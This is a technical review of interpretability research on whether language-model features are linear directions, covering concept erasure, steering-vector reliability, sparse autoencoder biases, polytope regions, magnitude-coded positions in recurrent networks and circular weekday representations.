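Concept erasure changes activations so that a probe can no longer detect a property. *LEACE* (Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues, 2023) proves that linear probes with intercepts do no better than a constant prediction exactly when every class has the same mean activation. The result covers all convex losses, including the usual ones for training probes. For such a loss, a probe's average loss on a class is at least its loss at the class mean. If the classes share a mean, giving every input the probe's prediction at that mean therefore does at least as well as the probe itself.

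Their eraser is an affine map, Px + b. Among all the affine maps that make the class means equal, it has the smallest average squared change to the activations. The best bias is

b = E[x] − P E[x]

where E[x] is the overall mean, and it keeps that mean in place. The matrix P alone determines whether the erasure succeeds, because adding the same constant to every vector can't make equal means differ.

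Suppose the two clusters in the example are equally common and the first coordinate is unrelated to the property. P then sets the second coordinate to zero. Without a bias, both centres move to (10, 0), an average squared change of 26. With the optimal bias of (0, 5), both move to (10, 5), an average squared change of 1. Linear probes fail equally in both cases, but without the bias, later layers receive vectors far from their normal inputs.

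*MidSteer* (Gaintseva, Stepanov and colleagues, 2026) proves that ordinary ablation is the optimal affine eraser when the activations have zero mean and equal variance in every direction. It proves a matching result for switching a concept to its opposite, where the usual method subtracts the component along r twice. In the example, the usual method moves (10, 4) to (10, −4), while reflecting about the mean gives (10, 6), the centre of the other cluster.

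*Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) notes that even after perfect erasure in this sense, when every affine score has the same average in both groups, a score may still tend to rank one group's members above the other's. Suppose everyone in one group scores 0, while three quarters of the other group score 1 and the rest score −3. Both groups average 0, but a random member of the second group outscores a random member of the first 75% of the time.

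Better erasure doesn't guarantee better control either. When Marshall and colleagues tried the LEACE eraser in preliminary experiments on refusal, it didn't make control more consistent and often made it worse.

### When steering fails

Choosing a better origin fixes only some failures. Braun tested contrastive activation addition in Llama 2 7B Chat on 36 datasets of behaviours and personality traits. Each training example gave two activations, one with the behaviour and one without, and the steering vector was the average difference between them. Steering was more reliable when the individual differences pointed in similar directions and when the two groups of activations were well separated along the steering vector.

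*Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2025), a shorter paper on the same tests, reports high agreement in the six most steerable datasets. In the six least steerable, the differences were scattered or even perpendicular to the steering vector. Datasets with lower agreement also had a larger share of examples that steering pushed the wrong way. Braun concludes that steering is unreliable when a single direction approximates the behaviour poorly. Moving the origin wouldn't help, because it leaves the differences unchanged, so such a behaviour isn't a good candidate for an affine feature either.

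Consistent directions aren't enough for steering to work. *What Roles Do System Prompts Really Assign* (2026) extracted vectors for occupational roles. In a Llama model, the vectors were stable and clearly separable but barely steered the model. The activations can also contain a role that the model doesn't express. Outside a role's domain, the models expressed it at most 35% of the time, but the vectors still identified the correct role in every case for a Qwen model and for five of six roles in the Llama model.

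*Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (Billa, 2026) predicts steering success from how closely a concept lines up with the model's output layer. The measure is how often the correct token gets the highest score when that layer is applied to activations from earlier layers. Across 24 pairs of answer classes in five models, the measure's peak value had a rank correlation of 0.86 to 0.91 with the largest steering effect. Steering was easy for continents but not for whether a number is odd or even.

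Gemma 2 2B's output layer never recovered the answer from a middle layer's activations, but a small nonlinear network trained to do so often did. Steering at that middle layer had no effect. Billa describes such concepts as nonlinearly encoded, but the evidence doesn't establish this, because the output layer is only one fixed linear readout. A linear probe trained on the same activations might have found the concept in another direction.

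Combining steering vectors is a confounded test of whether their effects add. *On the Limits of Steering Vectors for Preference-Aligned Generation* (2026) tested 36 vectors and combined up to four at a time. With more vectors combined, the traits became weaker and the text less coherent. Interactions between the traits could explain this, but so could the total size of the change, since adding several vectors can push activations further outside their usual range than adding one. Vectors extracted from prompts about style also lost much of their effect when applied to summaries and emails.

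### The two biases of a sparse autoencoder

A sparse autoencoder is a small network trained to rewrite activation vectors as sums of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. Its hidden neurons are called latents, and researchers often treat each one as a feature. In the notation of Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *Projecting Assumptions*, the encoder computes the latents z from an activation vector x, and the decoder computes a reconstruction x̂:

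z = g(Wᵀx + bₑ)

x̂ = Dz + b_d

The columns of D are the dictionary directions, and the activation function g sets most latents to zero. When every latent is zero, the output is the decoder bias b_d. Each active latent adds a displacement from that point, so the decoder bias is the origin for the dictionary directions.

Moving this origin can change which features a researcher finds. Each row of the table describes a sparse autoencoder that reconstructs both centres exactly, using at most one active latent at a time.

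| Decoder bias | Dictionary directions | Natural interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | Towards (10, 4) and towards (10, 6) | Two very similar features |
| (10, 4) | (0, 1) | One feature, present or absent |
| (10, 5) | (0, −1) and (0, 1) | Two opposite features |

Training usually penalises active latents. This favours placing the origin at the more common cluster, because vectors there can be reconstructed without any active latents. If most texts lack the property, the best origin is (10, 4) and the single latent signals the property's presence. If most texts have it, the best origin is (10, 6) and the latent signals its absence. The decoder bias therefore depends on how common the property is in the training data, and needn't match any zero point that matters in the model's own computation.

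The encoder bias acts as a threshold. A negative bias removes interference but no longer preserves exact scaling, as with the neurons that read out crowded features. With a bias of −0.4, weighted inputs of 0.5 and 1 become 0.1 and 0.6. A JumpReLU preserves scaling above its threshold because it outputs zero up to that threshold and passes larger values unchanged. With a threshold of 0.4, the same inputs remain 0.5 and 1.

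An encoder bias may also be large because it corrects for the origin, which has nothing to do with filtering. Many sparse autoencoders subtract a vector c, the pre-encoder bias, from x before encoding it. Since w · (x − c) + b equals w · x + (b − w · c), an encoder without this step can do the same thing by using b − w · c as its bias. We therefore can't tell from the size of an encoder bias alone how much of it is a threshold and how much corrects for the origin.

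### Where each latent switches on

Hindupur and colleagues found that the set of activation vectors for which a ReLU or JumpReLU latent is on is a half-space, meaning everything on one side of a flat boundary. Changing the bias moves the boundary, but the set remains a half-space, so a single latent can isolate a concept only if a flat boundary separates the concept from everything else.

They also give a lemma that if the encoder bias is zero, every region is an unbounded hyperpyramid with flat faces and a single corner, at the origin. These regions are the cones of a bias-free ReLU layer. They have a corner only if the weight vectors span the whole space, which is normal for a sparse autoencoder because it has more latents than dimensions.

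A TopK sparse autoencoder keeps only the k largest pre-activations. Without an encoder bias, latent m ranks above latent q when (wₘ − w_q) · x is positive, so every boundary again passes through the origin. The set of activations that turn on a given latent is a union of cones, which can fit a concept more flexibly than a half-space. Typical implementations subtract a pre-encoder bias from the activation, which moves the corner of every cone from the origin to the bias. Doubling an activation's displacement from the bias then doubles every latent that is on and switches none on or off. This architecture therefore represents a feature's strength as length along a direction from the bias, regardless of how the data are distributed.

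Hindupur and colleagues designed SpaDE to show that other shapes are possible. It measures the distance from an activation vector to learned points called prototypes. Each latent is active only near its own prototype, so it can isolate a bounded cluster surrounded by others.

### Which concepts each type recovers

The first experiment used six round clusters in the plane, spaced 60 degrees apart around the origin, at distances alternating between 1 and 3 units. Each latent received an F1 score, which has a maximum of 1 and combines precision (of the points that activate the latent, the share in the cluster) with recall (of the points in the cluster, the share that activate the latent).

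ReLU and JumpReLU latents had an F1 score of 1 on an outer cluster but at most 0.5 on an inner one. Each latent is active on a half-plane, and the centres of the outer clusters form a triangle around the inner ones, so any half-plane that contains an inner centre also contains at least one outer centre. A latent that is active on one inner cluster and the two outer clusters beside it has a precision of one third and a recall of 1, which gives an F1 score of 0.5. A half-plane that contained one inner cluster and only one outer cluster would score 0.67, so the trained latents did worse than the best a half-plane can do.

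Each inner cluster has its own direction from zero, but a ReLU latent can't isolate it because the latent also responds to larger vectors in neighbouring directions. SpaDE scored 1 on both clusters, although it sometimes split one cluster among several groups of latents.

TopK latents could have separated all six clusters by angle, but they did somewhat poorly on both the inner cluster and the outer one. TopK also had by far the lowest reconstruction error when many latents were on, because it used two latents as perpendicular axes, which can describe any point in the plane without identifying any of the clusters. Accurate reconstruction is therefore poor evidence that a dictionary has found the right features.

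A second experiment used five clusters in a 128-dimensional space, which varied along 6, 14, 30, 62 and 126 dimensions. TopK uses the same number of latents, k, for every input, and it explained 80% of a cluster's variance only when k exceeded the cluster's dimension. The other types of autoencoder used more latents for clusters with more dimensions and reconstructed nearly all the clusters well.

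Hindupur and colleagues chose these clusters to break the assumptions of particular designs, so the results don't measure how common such shapes are in language models. They also trained a small transformer on an artificial grammar. There, SpaDE had latents that matched parts of speech perfectly, while the best ReLU and JumpReLU latents scored lower. In the image model DINOv2, SpaDE matched a few of ten image classes perfectly. All these tests used mutually exclusive categories, which suit a method based on distance. Features that occur together at varying strengths might favour a different design.

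### What a researcher may infer

By design, all of these tools except SpaDE can return only directions. Any two groups of activations with different means have a difference vector. A linear probe with an intercept can fit almost any labelling of 769 vectors in 768 dimensions, even a random one, so its accuracy on its training data can be meaningless. An ordinary sparse autoencoder describes every activation vector as an origin plus a weighted sum of fixed directions, even if the data lie on a curve. *Taxonomy, Opportunities, and Challenges of Representation Engineering for Large Language Models* (2025) points out that linear probes and linear steering methods miss any nonlinear part of a concept.

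Lee and colleagues list nearly 40 papers that invoke the linear representation hypothesis to justify tools like these, compared with eleven that report supporting examples and six that report counterexamples. The first group's results are still valid observations about particular models. But researchers who use only linear tools can't rule out that a nonlinear one would have described the same activations better.

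If a probe is accurate on examples it wasn't trained on, a flat boundary separates the classes in data of that kind. If a steering vector works on new data, moving activations along one line changes the behaviour over the range tested. Both results are compatible with a feature that starts far from the origin, and neither shows that the model represents a feature's strength as the length of a vector.

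A researcher could test scaling directly by varying a feature's strength in the input, such as the intensity of a sentiment, in known steps and recording the activations. If the feature is affine, the average displacements from a fixed reference point should lie along one line and grow in proportion to the strength. If the feature is linear, the reference point should also have no component along that line.

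## What cones and bounded regions imply for features as directions

The shape of a network's regions, whether cones or bounded, doesn't determine whether its features are directions. Regions describe how later layers treat an activation vector, while the linear representation hypothesis is about how features combine to produce that vector.

### The argument from cones

The argument that features must be directions in a bias-free network has three steps:

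1. The layers that receive an activation vector form a ReLU network without biases, so all their regions are cones.
2. Multiplying the vector by a positive number therefore never changes its region or the predicted class, so both depend only on the vector's direction.
3. Features are therefore directions.

Step 1 is a theorem and step 2 follows from it, but step 3 doesn't follow, because a property can depend only on a vector's direction without being a direction. For example, the angle of a vector in the plane depends only on its direction, but the vector's length along a fixed direction doesn't measure that angle, whichever direction we choose.

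A bias-free ReLU network can compute max(x, y), which scales with its inputs (doubling both doubles the output) but isn't additive. Its values at (1, 0) and (0, 1) sum to 2, while its value at (1, 1) is 1.

Suppose x and y are the strengths of two features in the input, and the early layers of a bias-free network produce the activation vector max(x, y) × (2, 1). Each feature alone at strength 1 gives (2, 1). Both together also give (2, 1), but additivity requires (4, 2). All the network's regions are cones, but its activations don't represent these features in the way the hypothesis requires.

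Homogeneity also guarantees less than the hypothesis needs, because it applies only when the whole vector is scaled by the same factor. For example, max(x, y) doubles from 3 to 6 when (1, 3) becomes (2, 6), but it stays at 3 when only the first feature doubles, giving (2, 3). In real inputs, one feature usually gets stronger while others stay the same.

If the whole network were both homogeneous and additive, it would be linear, and its ReLUs would serve no purpose. The hypothesis doesn't require the network to be linear, because it concerns only the map from features to the activation vector.

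### What a cone can contain

A cone can be wide. Two neurons with pre-activations x₁ and x₂ divide the plane into quadrants, and the quadrant where both are on contains every direction between 0 and 90 degrees. If one feature lies near the x₁ axis and another near the x₂ axis, all mixtures of the two fall in the same cone, so we can't tell from the cone which feature is stronger.

There can also be far more cones than features. A bias-free layer with 40 neurons and 10 inputs has more than 585 million cones, and that many features seems implausible in a 10-dimensional space.

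The same direction can have different effects in neighbouring cones. In a network without biases that computes max(x, y), two cones meet along the line x = y, which runs through the origin. Adding (1, 0) to (3, 1) raises the output from 3 to 4, but adding it to (1, 3) leaves the output at 3. Steering this network along (1, 0) would therefore work on some inputs and fail on others.

### Directions that work in every region

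A network with biases can still have a direction that has the same effect everywhere. The function x + max(0, y − 1) has a boundary at y = 1, which does not pass through the origin. On both sides of this boundary, adding (1, 0) to the input raises the output by 1.

A direction can have the same effect inside a bounded region as outside it. The expression max(0, x + 1) − max(0, −x − 1) − 1 equals x everywhere, although its two neurons switch at x = −1. A similar pair can switch at x = 1, and a network can average the two expressions to compute x. If other neurons switch at y = −1 and y = 1, the four boundaries enclose a square. The direction (1, 0) can have the same effect on both sides of these boundaries, because the affine maps on either side of a boundary can have the same rate of change along one direction and different rates along another.

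### From cougar to cheetah

The debate about regions and directions began with an experiment by Black, Sharkey and colleagues (2022), in *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens*. They gave the image classifier InceptionV1 a picture of a cougar and scaled up the activations in a hidden layer. This kept the direction of the activation vector the same, but the network now classified the picture as a cheetah. They concluded that a direction keeps its meaning only over some range of lengths, and proposed that the boundaries of regions, which they call polytopes, might mark the limits of that range.

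They attributed the change of class to the network's nonlinearity. But nonlinearity alone isn't enough, since a bias-free ReLU network is nonlinear and its prediction never changes when its activations are scaled up. The original InceptionV1 had no batch normalisation, but the version they used did. After training, batch normalisation shifts each channel by a fixed amount, so it acts as a bias. The convolutions, ReLUs and pooling operations between the hidden layer and the output are all homogeneous, so added constants must have caused the change.

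In the earlier example with five features in the plane, a negative bias filtered out false readings at normal strength but let them through at double strength. Something similar may have happened to the cougar, if a faint response to spots passed its threshold once every activation was larger. In that case, the thresholds in later layers would have failed, but the hidden layer could still represent spots as a direction. Black and colleagues saw the result as a reason to modify the view that features are directions rather than abandon it, partly because the new class was often related to the old one.

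### A shell of boundaries

Black and colleagues then measured how densely boundaries lie along a ray from the origin. For pairs of nearby points, they counted the later neurons that were on at one point and off at the other, then divided by the distance between the points. The density peaked about halfway between the original activation vector and the origin. They found this shell of boundaries in every direction they tried, including random ones, but not in untrained networks.

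They weren't sure why the shell exists, but suspected a connection with the geometry of high-dimensional balls, which have most of their volume near the surface. The shell requires biases or other constants, because a ray from the origin crosses no boundaries in a bias-free network. Biases usually start at zero, which would explain why untrained networks lack the shell.

The position of the shell roughly indicates how large the constants are. If we multiply an activation vector x by c, a neuron in the next layer switches when c(w · x) + b = 0, or c = −b/(w · x). A neuron with a weighted input of 2 and a bias of −1 switches at c = 0.5. A peak near the halfway point therefore suggests that many neurons have constants about half as large as their weighted inputs. The estimate is rough because the count includes neurons in deeper layers, which can switch several times along a ray.

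Black and colleagues had predicted that the class would change where boundaries are dense. Instead, they saw many changes far from the origin, where boundaries are sparse. They suggested that large activation vectors can move a long way even under small transformations.

The net bias offers a simpler explanation, because it can change the predicted class without the vector crossing a boundary. Within one region, each class score is an affine function of the scaling factor t. If the cougar's score is t + 4 and the cheetah's is 2t, the cheetah's score overtakes the cougar's at t = 4, even though no neuron switches on or off. Without a net bias, both scores would be multiples of t, so neither could overtake the other. Directions are scale-invariant within a region only where the net bias is negligible, although Black and colleagues expected this to hold in every region.

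Their results also include evidence that directions can work across regions. They took activations from an MLP block of GPT-2 small and applied non-negative matrix factorisation, which approximated every activation vector as a sum of positive multiples of 64 directions. Separately, they grouped the same activations by which neurons were on. The directions were largely monosemantic, meaning that the activations most closely aligned with a given direction mostly shared one meaning. This was true even though GPT-2 has biases.

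However, the test doesn't show that vectors along a direction keep the same meaning at every length. Black and colleagues measured alignment by cosine similarity, which ignores length, and displayed only the examples with the highest values. A direction could pass this test even if short vectors along it meant something else.

In InceptionV1, they also found slightly more boundaries per unit of distance between images of different classes than between images of the same class. The difference grew in later layers and was absent in an untrained network. Biases needn't be the cause, because boundaries through the origin can also be denser between classes that differ in direction.

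### The objection from LayerNorm

In an online discussion of the paper, a commenter asked how meaningful regions could persist in a transformer, since LayerNorm rescales the residual-stream vector before every block. Rescaling preserves the vector's direction but could move it into the wrong region. The scaling factor is hard for the model to control because it depends on all the features present at once. The commenter therefore expected training to strongly favour meaningful directions over meaningful regions.

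Suppose a vector contains two features at right angles, with strengths 3 and 4. Its length is 5, so rescaling it to length 1 turns the 3 into 0.6. If a third feature with strength 12 is also present, at right angles to both, the length is 13 and the 3 becomes 0.23. A neuron that turns on above 0.5 detects the first feature in one case and misses it in the other, although the feature's original strength is the same. Absolute strength is therefore a poor basis for a code. But rescaling preserves the ratio of 3 to 4, so a code could still use regions that depend on ratios.

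The authors thought the objection was reasonable, and replied that a network can have both meaningful directions and meaningful regions. They wrote that if every boundary passed through the origin, all regions would be unbounded and would "essentially be directions". They hadn't looked closely at LayerNorm and didn't know how strong the effect was.

The word "essentially" hides a gap in step 3 of the argument from cones, because each region would be a set of directions, possibly a very wide one, rather than a single direction. The argument also depends on where the boundaries are, not on whether the regions are unbounded. For example, the neuron with weights (3, 4) and bias −10 divides the plane into two unbounded regions, but doubling the point (1, 1) moves it from one region to the other.

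The commenter also seems right that the view of features as directions never required networks to be linear. On that view, activation functions turn meaningful directions in one layer into new meaningful directions in the next, so the existence of regions alone is not evidence against it.

### Do biases only open and close gates?

Satkiewicz, Corizzo and Pietroń (2025), in *Pulling Back the Curtain on Deep Networks*, defend a view on which biases matter little to the directions a network uses. They write an activation function as a gate multiplied by the pre-activation. For a ReLU, the gate is 1 when the neuron is on and 0 when it's off. Biases, they argue, mainly shift which gates open, without "contributing a direction of their own". To illustrate this, they describe a layer that uses its biases to set the gates but leaves them out of the output:

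x̃ = g(Wx + b) ⊙ Wx

Here g is the gate and ⊙ again means entry-by-entry multiplication. The table compares this version with the ordinary neuron that has weights (3, 4) and bias −10.

| Input | Weighted input | Ordinary output | Output with the bias only in the gate |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | 7 | 0 | 0 |
| (2, 2) | 14 | 4 | 14 |
| (4, 4) | 28 | 18 | 28 |

The two versions always turn on for the same inputs. They differ in how strongly they activate, because the gated version preserves scaling above the threshold, like the JumpReLU in some sparse autoencoders, and the ordinary neuron doesn't.

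The view is correct about gradients within a region, which depend only on the weights. But which neurons are on depends on the input's length as well as its direction. The ordinary neuron has a gradient of (0, 0) at (1, 1) and (3, 4) at (2, 2), although both inputs point the same way. Shifting the gates is therefore enough to make the relevant direction depend on strength, which is the difficulty Black and colleagues raised.

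Biases can also add a direction to a layer's output, as the offset in GPT-2's final LayerNorm does, so we have to measure features from a different point.

Satkiewicz and colleagues also point out that batch normalisation often makes the preceding layer's biases redundant. However, batch normalisation usually adds its own learned offset, which takes their place.

Their experiments don't test the claim about biases. They changed how gradients pass backwards through three image classifiers, which improved attributions in 46 of 60 comparisons. But they didn't vary the biases, and they say their implementation doesn't model the contributions of biases.

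### Stable regions in language models

Most boundaries between linear regions seem to make little difference to a language model's output. Janiak, Karwowski and colleagues (2024), in *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs*, took pairs of prompts such as "The house at the end of the street was very" and the same prompt with "in" as the last word. Let A and B be the two residual-stream vectors at the last token after the first layer. The researchers replaced A with the mixture A + α(B − A), increased α from 0 to 1 in small steps, and measured how far the vector after the last layer moved.

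For dissimilar prompts like these, the output barely changed at first, jumped near the middle and then barely changed again. For similar prompts, such as two that ended in "a cloud of mist" and "a cloud of dust", the output changed at a fairly steady rate. Janiak and colleagues call the areas where the output hardly changes stable regions.

A path between two dissimilar prompts seemed to cross only one boundary between stable regions. In Qwen2 0.5B, hundreds or thousands of gates in the last layer changed sign along the same path. The path must cross even more linear-region boundaries than that, because the researchers counted gates in only one layer and compared only the two ends of the path. They didn't measure the size of stable regions directly, so the evidence that stable regions are much larger than linear regions is indirect.

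Black and colleagues suggested that a feature might correspond to a group of neighbouring regions with similar affine maps. If so, the shape of a single region is weak evidence about whether a feature is a direction, because a group of bounded regions could cover a long stretch of a ray from the origin, and a group of cones could cover much of the space.

Janiak and colleagues repeated the test on 1,000 pairs of unrelated extracts from books. Among models of up to 7 billion parameters, the jump was sharper in larger ones, and it grew sharper during training. In untrained models the output changed at a nearly constant rate. They saw similar results in GPT, Pythia, Phi and Llama models, but not in Gemma.

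Stable regions don't require bias parameters, because they appear in the OLMo models, which have none. OLMo's layer normalisation also lacks learned gains and offsets. Constants from other sources and the fixed scales of the activation functions could still contribute to these regions.

Moving from one prompt's vector to another's changes mainly the direction, so the results don't show whether stable regions are cones. They also aren't evidence against the linear representation hypothesis. A flat response means that small changes in the vector don't affect the output of later layers, just as they wouldn't affect a thresholded neuron below its threshold. The vector could still represent a feature's strength as length along a direction.

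### Position stored as magnitude

A clearer exception to the hypothesis comes from small recurrent networks, which read a sequence one token at a time and keep a single activation vector as their memory. In *Recurrent Neural Networks Learn to Store and Generate Sequences using Non-Linear Representations*, Csordás, Manning and colleagues (2024) trained recurrent networks called GRUs to memorise up to nine random tokens and repeat them in order. In the smallest networks, a token's vector had the same direction at every position, and its length encoded the position.

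Suppose that token A is (1, 0), token B is (0, 1) and the three positions have scales of 1, 0.1 and 0.01. The sequence A, B, A becomes

(1, 0) + (0, 0.1) + (0.01, 0) = (1.01, 0.1)

To decode it, the network outputs the token with the largest component, A, and subtracts (1, 0). That leaves (0.01, 0.1), so the next token is B. Subtracting (0, 0.1) leaves (0.01, 0), so the third token is A. Csordás and colleagues compare this to peeling an onion.

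Here additivity holds but scaling fails, the reverse of max(x, y). The vectors for the separate tokens sum exactly, but a vector made ten times longer represents the same token at an earlier position instead of a stronger version of it.

Csordás and colleagues tested this account by changing the memory vector in ways that should replace chosen tokens in the output. The table shows how often the network then produced the intended sequence.

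| Memory size | Separate subspace for each position | Separate subspace for each pair of neighbouring tokens | Magnitude for each position |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 0% | 1% | 87% |
| 256 | 18% | 97% | 91% |
| 1,024 | 100% | 100% | 94% |

In the smallest networks, only changes based on magnitude worked. The larger ones had linear subspaces, as the hypothesis predicts. Limited space may explain the difference, since 30 possible tokens in nine positions make 270 combinations, and a 64-dimensional memory has at most 64 orthogonal directions. But the changes based on magnitude also worked in the large networks, so their success alone doesn't show that a network uses a magnitude code.

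Biases are probably not the cause. At each step, a GRU computes

h_new = (1 − z) ⊙ h_old + z ⊙ u

where h is the memory, u is the new content and z is a gate between 0 and 1. In the small networks, all the gates closed gradually as the sequence went on, so each token entered the memory at a smaller scale than the last. The gates do have biases, but a bias is the same at every step and can't make a gate close over time. The changing memory has to do that.

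A network could store order as magnitude even without biases. The gate is a sigmoid, which equals 0.5 when its input is zero. If the gate stayed at 0.5, each new token would halve everything already in memory, and the magnitude of each token's contribution would show how recent the token was.

Csordás and colleagues did not look for onion codes in transformers. Normalisation wouldn't rule these codes out, because it preserves the ratios between the magnitudes of the onion's layers. But to decode the stored sequence, the network must receive each output token as input before it can read the next one, so the method suits reciting a sequence better than looking up an arbitrary item.

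### Additivity and the missing constant

*A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations* (Zhang and McCoy, 2026) states the linear representation hypothesis purely in terms of additivity, as the claim that an activation vector equals the sum of one vector for each concept present. The formula has no term for how strongly each concept is present.

A plain sum of token vectors can't distinguish the sequence 2, 1, 7 from 2, 7, 1. An alternative gives every token a vector f and every position a vector r. It represents each token in its position by the products of each entry of f with each entry of r, then adds these representations across the sequence. Multiplying the sum by a matrix and adding a constant vector b gives the activation vector. In small recurrent networks trained to copy or reverse sequences, activation vectors built this way led to the correct output 99.97% of the time.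 In three large language models, the formula accounted for over 60% of the variation in activations for simple sentences.

The magnitude code fits this formula if each position vector r is a single number. This explains why linear readouts fail on it. Zhang and McCoy's method for recovering the token at a given position requires linearly independent position vectors, but single numbers are all multiples of one another.

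The constant b cancels whenever we subtract one activation vector from another. For example, the vector for 2, 5, 7 minus the vector for 2, 1, 7 depends only on the change from 1 to 5 in the second position. Analogies such as "king minus man plus woman is queen" therefore test additivity, but not whether features start from zero or from some other point.

### Circles with a moving centre

Some language models represent the days of the week as points on a circle. Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, found such circles by clustering the dictionary directions of sparse autoencoders. By intervening on the circles, they showed that Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B use them to answer questions that require adding days or months. The paper was originally titled *Not All Language Model Features Are Linear*. The revised title is more accurate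 because a circle lies in a two-dimensional subspace, and Engels and colleagues now agree that it's linear in that sense.

Their definition of a multi-dimensional feature allows a constant shift, so the circle's centre need not be at the origin. Biases might affect where the centre lies, but the circle doesn't require them, because it appears in Llama 3, which has no bias parameters.

Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, not a Ring*, asked whether the points between two days of the week mean anything. They moved activations around the circle of days in an early layer of Llama 3.1 8B and found that activations in a late layer changed slowly near each day and quickly in between. The insensitive areas extended outwards from the centre of the circle, like seven spokes. The researchers interpret the days as seven separate states, but caution that low sensitivity may not reliably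 show where activations normally lie.

Distance from the centre of the circle appears to encode confidence. In sentences such as "Usually on Monday, sometimes on Tuesday, her flight leaves", activations moved towards the centre as the two days became more equally likely. When the days were equally likely, activations were 21–27% closer to the centre than when one day was certain, but their angle stayed close to that of a single day. This resembles the scaling in the linear representation hypothesis, except that length is measured from the centre of the circle instead of from zero.

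The position of that centre depends on the text. Gupta and colleagues took thousands of web extracts that ended in the name of a day and made seven versions of each, one for every day. The preceding words mainly shifted all seven activations together, without rotating the circle. Activations for the same day were scattered with a typical radius of 0.65 times the circle's radius. Subtracting each extract's average over its seven versions reduced this to 0.23.

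No bias parameter can produce a shift that varies with the text, but additivity predicts such a shift, because the context adds one vector and the day adds another. The prediction holds only approximately, since some contexts also changed the size of the circle. For any single text, the context's contribution is fixed and acts like a bias for the weekday feature. By the lifting argument, even cones in the full activation space could then look like off-centre or bounded shapes in the plane of the circle. A probe with one fixed intercept, or a sparse autoencoder with one decoder bias, can match the circle's centre only on average.

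Time of day has its own direction, almost perpendicular to the plane of the circle. Engels and colleagues found that phrases such as "early morning" shift a day's activation slightly towards the day before, which suggested that the circle might represent time continuously. Gupta and colleagues reproduced these shifts, but irrelevant phrases such as "very rainy" caused shifts of similar size. Moving an activation halfway to the next day changed the model's predicted hour by less than 0.02 hours, while an equally large move perpendicular to the circle changed it by one to two hours.

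### Different representations in the same model

A single model can represent some features linearly and others not. Lee and colleagues cite work on GPT-J and OLMo 7B that found linear representations of relations whose two parts often occur together in text, such as a country and its capital, but not of rarer pairings, such as a company and its chief executive. Each model uses the same parameters for both kinds of relation, and OLMo has no biases, so the presence or absence of biases can't explain the difference. How often the pairs occur in the training data is a more plausible explanation.

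Comparisons between models suggest the same thing. The survey also lists spiral representations of numbers in both Pythia 6.9B, which has biases, and Llama 3 8B, which doesn't. Barez and colleagues conclude that the linear representation hypothesis is a useful approximation in some settings rather than a universal law. The most direct test of whether biases matter would be to train otherwise identical language models with and without them and compare how they represent the same features, but nobody appears to have done this.
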